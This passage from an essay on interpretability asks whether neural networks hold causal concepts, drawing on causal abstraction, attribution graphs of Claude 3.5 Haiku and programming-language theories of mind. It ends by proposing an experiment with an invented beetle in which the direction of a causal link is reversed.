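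*Parasite Features* (2026) gives a stronger reason for caution by showing that linear maps can combine causally unrelated features to imitate the variable the analyst is looking for. With one of the more flexible maps, the gender of a sentence's subject could control whether the verb was singular or plural. Such a finding doesn't prove that the real variable is missing, since the network may represent it non-linearly.

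A successful swap is therefore weak evidence on its own. It becomes much stronger if the same kind of map fails on an untrained network and on a rival algorithm.

### Tracing a single diagnosis

Causal abstraction tests a hypothesis the analyst already has, whereas attribution graphs can suggest links that nobody had guessed. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues used these graphs to study Claude 3.5 Haiku, an older Anthropic model.

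They first trained a stand-in for parts of Haiku, built from units called features, which correspond to a single recognisable idea more often than the model's own neurons do. For each prompt, they calculated how much each active feature contributed to later features and to the answer, and kept the strongest links as a graph. The stand-in may work differently from Haiku, so they also suppressed features in Haiku itself to see whether the answer changed as the graph predicted.

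In one prompt, the researchers described a woman 30 weeks pregnant with abdominal pain, a headache and high blood pressure, and asked which other symptom a doctor should check for. Haiku suggested visual disturbances. In the graph, features for the pregnancy and the symptoms led to features for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that the prompt hadn't mentioned, and those led to features for its other signs. When the researchers suppressed the pre-eclampsia features, Haiku suggested decreased appetite instead, which fits a gallbladder problem.

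This is closer to the knowledge-based view than a single concept vector is, because it shows a network using a disease to connect several of the disease's signs. However, Lindsey and colleagues found the method satisfactory for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Each graph also covers only one prompt, and the method doesn't explain how the model chooses which earlier words to use.

The arrows also show only the order of the computation. The graph runs from effect to cause between blood pressure and pre-eclampsia, and from cause to effect between pre-eclampsia and visual disturbances, but it doesn't distinguish the two kinds of arrow. Haiku may have learned that pre-eclampsia causes visual disturbances, or only that medical texts mention them together.

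### Whether a causal graph would be enough

Even a method that found the right causal graph might not have found a naive theory. In *Theories of Mind as Domain-Specific Languages of Thought*, Chandra, Ragan-Kelley and colleagues (2026) argue this about our everyday understanding of other people. They compare a causal graph to a circuit diagram, which applies the theory of electromagnetism to one device but isn't the theory itself. A graph has a fixed number of variables and arrows, while people can apply the same understanding of minds to any number of agents in any situation.

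One richer option is a causal grammar, a set of rules for producing graphs. A rule that beliefs and desires influence actions, for instance, could produce a graph for one person or for ten. But ordinary causal graphs can't represent reasoning about someone else's reasoning. Probabilistic programs can, because they combine instructions for handling chance with a full programming language. Each program still describes only one situation, so Chandra and colleagues propose that a theory is like a small programming language, in which people write a new program for each situation.

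Their example is memo, a programming language with instructions such as "thinks", "knows" and "chooses". Suppose Zoe wants to meet Ali after work but doesn't know which bar he will choose. In a general-purpose probabilistic language, a careless programmer can write a program in which Zoe picks the bar where Ali is. The program runs and puts their chance of meeting at nearly 100%, as if Zoe knew his choice. Memo rejects the equivalent program. On this view, a theory's content lies largely in what its language doesn't allow.

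Reasoning about reasoning matters a great deal for understanding people but very little for understanding birds, whereas the problem with fixed graphs is more general. The adults who answered Asplin's question about the hoatzin's chicks probably had a concept of a bird that didn't include surgeons, so they had to extend it on the spot. The general rule about living things that Asplin credits them with is closer to a causal grammar than to a finished graph. Keil and Wilson's "modes of construal", the rough expectations about what sort of cause matters in a domain, are also closer to a causal grammar.

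Some concepts can be represented more simply. A graph with four features was enough to predict how Rehder's students rated shrimp. Chandra and colleagues support their proposal mainly with worked examples, which show that a programming language could represent a theory of mind but not that people have such a language in their heads.

If they are right, an attribution graph for one prompt is comparable to one program, and a researcher would need to compare graphs for many prompts to find a network's theory. The researcher would look for rules the graphs share, and for links that never appear even where they would have been easy to make.

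### A test that reverses the link

An experiment could test whether a model represents the direction of a causal link by reversing the link and keeping everything else the same. Suppose researchers invent a beetle called a velk. Some velks have a certain compound in their blood, and some have thick shells. The researchers train several copies of a language model on the same descriptions of 1,000 velks, of which 608 have both features, 192 have only the compound, 40 have only a thick shell and 160 have neither.

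One copy also gets text stating that the compound makes the shell thicken, and another gets text stating that a thick shell makes the compound build up. A control copy gets only text stating that the two tend to occur together. Some causal sentences should name the cause first and others the effect, so that word order doesn't reveal which is the cause.

These proportions match those in the wings and flight example, so they fit either direction equally well. The copies should agree about velks found in the wild but disagree about velks that someone has altered.

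| Question | If the compound thickens the shell | If a thick shell builds up the compound |
|---|---|---|
| How likely is a thick shell in a velk found without the compound? | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| How likely is a thick shell if a scientist blocks the compound from birth? | 0.2 | 0.648 |
| How likely is the compound if a scientist keeps the shell thin from birth? | 0.8 | 0.545 |

The questions should not repeat the causal sentence, because a model could then apply a link it had just read. Some should not mention causes at all. For example, the researchers could ask a copy to advise a farmer who wants velks with thicker shells. If the copy uses the link in its advice, the link is more plausibly part of its concept of a velk, and not just a sentence it can recite.

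The analysts examining the copies should not know which is which. Concept vectors would probably not help them, because the probe sets would be the same for every copy and, as with wings and flight, the angle between two vectors can't show which feature is the cause.

Measuring how each feature affects the answer "velk" might not help either. In Rehder's theory, how well an animal fits the category depends on its likelihood, which is the same in both versions. But if causes count for more simply because they are causes, the compound should matter more in one copy and the shell in the other. Running the same test on people could therefore help decide between these two explanations of how people classify things.

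Analysts could reveal the reversal by measuring a causal effect on a different output. They would edit a text to say that a scientist had blocked the compound, then measure how the model's answer about the shell changed. They would have to avoid supplying their own causal graph, because the result would then depend on the graph they chose.

A causal concept graph model trained on the labels of the 1,000 velks would have no basis for learning different arrows in the two versions. De Felice and colleagues' method could get the direction right if its language model had access to the causal sentences. But the direction would then come from the documents, so the analysts would learn nothing more about the copies.

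Causal abstraction is more promising. The analysts could write one algorithm for each direction, use some of the questions to train a linear alignment map for each algorithm, and test the maps on the rest. For each copy given text about a cause, the algorithm with the matching direction should fit better. Neither algorithm should fit the control copy clearly better than the other, and neither should fit an untrained network.

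Attribution graphs could then help locate the knowledge. The analysts would look for links that contribute to a copy's answers about altered velks but not to its answers about velks found in the wild. Suppressing such a link should change only the answers about altered velks.

The copies' own answers provide a check on all these methods. Suppose the copy that read that thick shells build up the compound is asked how likely a thick shell is after a scientist blocks the compound, and it answers 0.2 instead of 0.648. It is treating the altered velk like one found in the wild without the compound. If a method still reports an arrow from shell to compound in that copy, the arrow isn't guiding the copy's answers about interventions, and the method may have found only a trace of the sentence the copy read.
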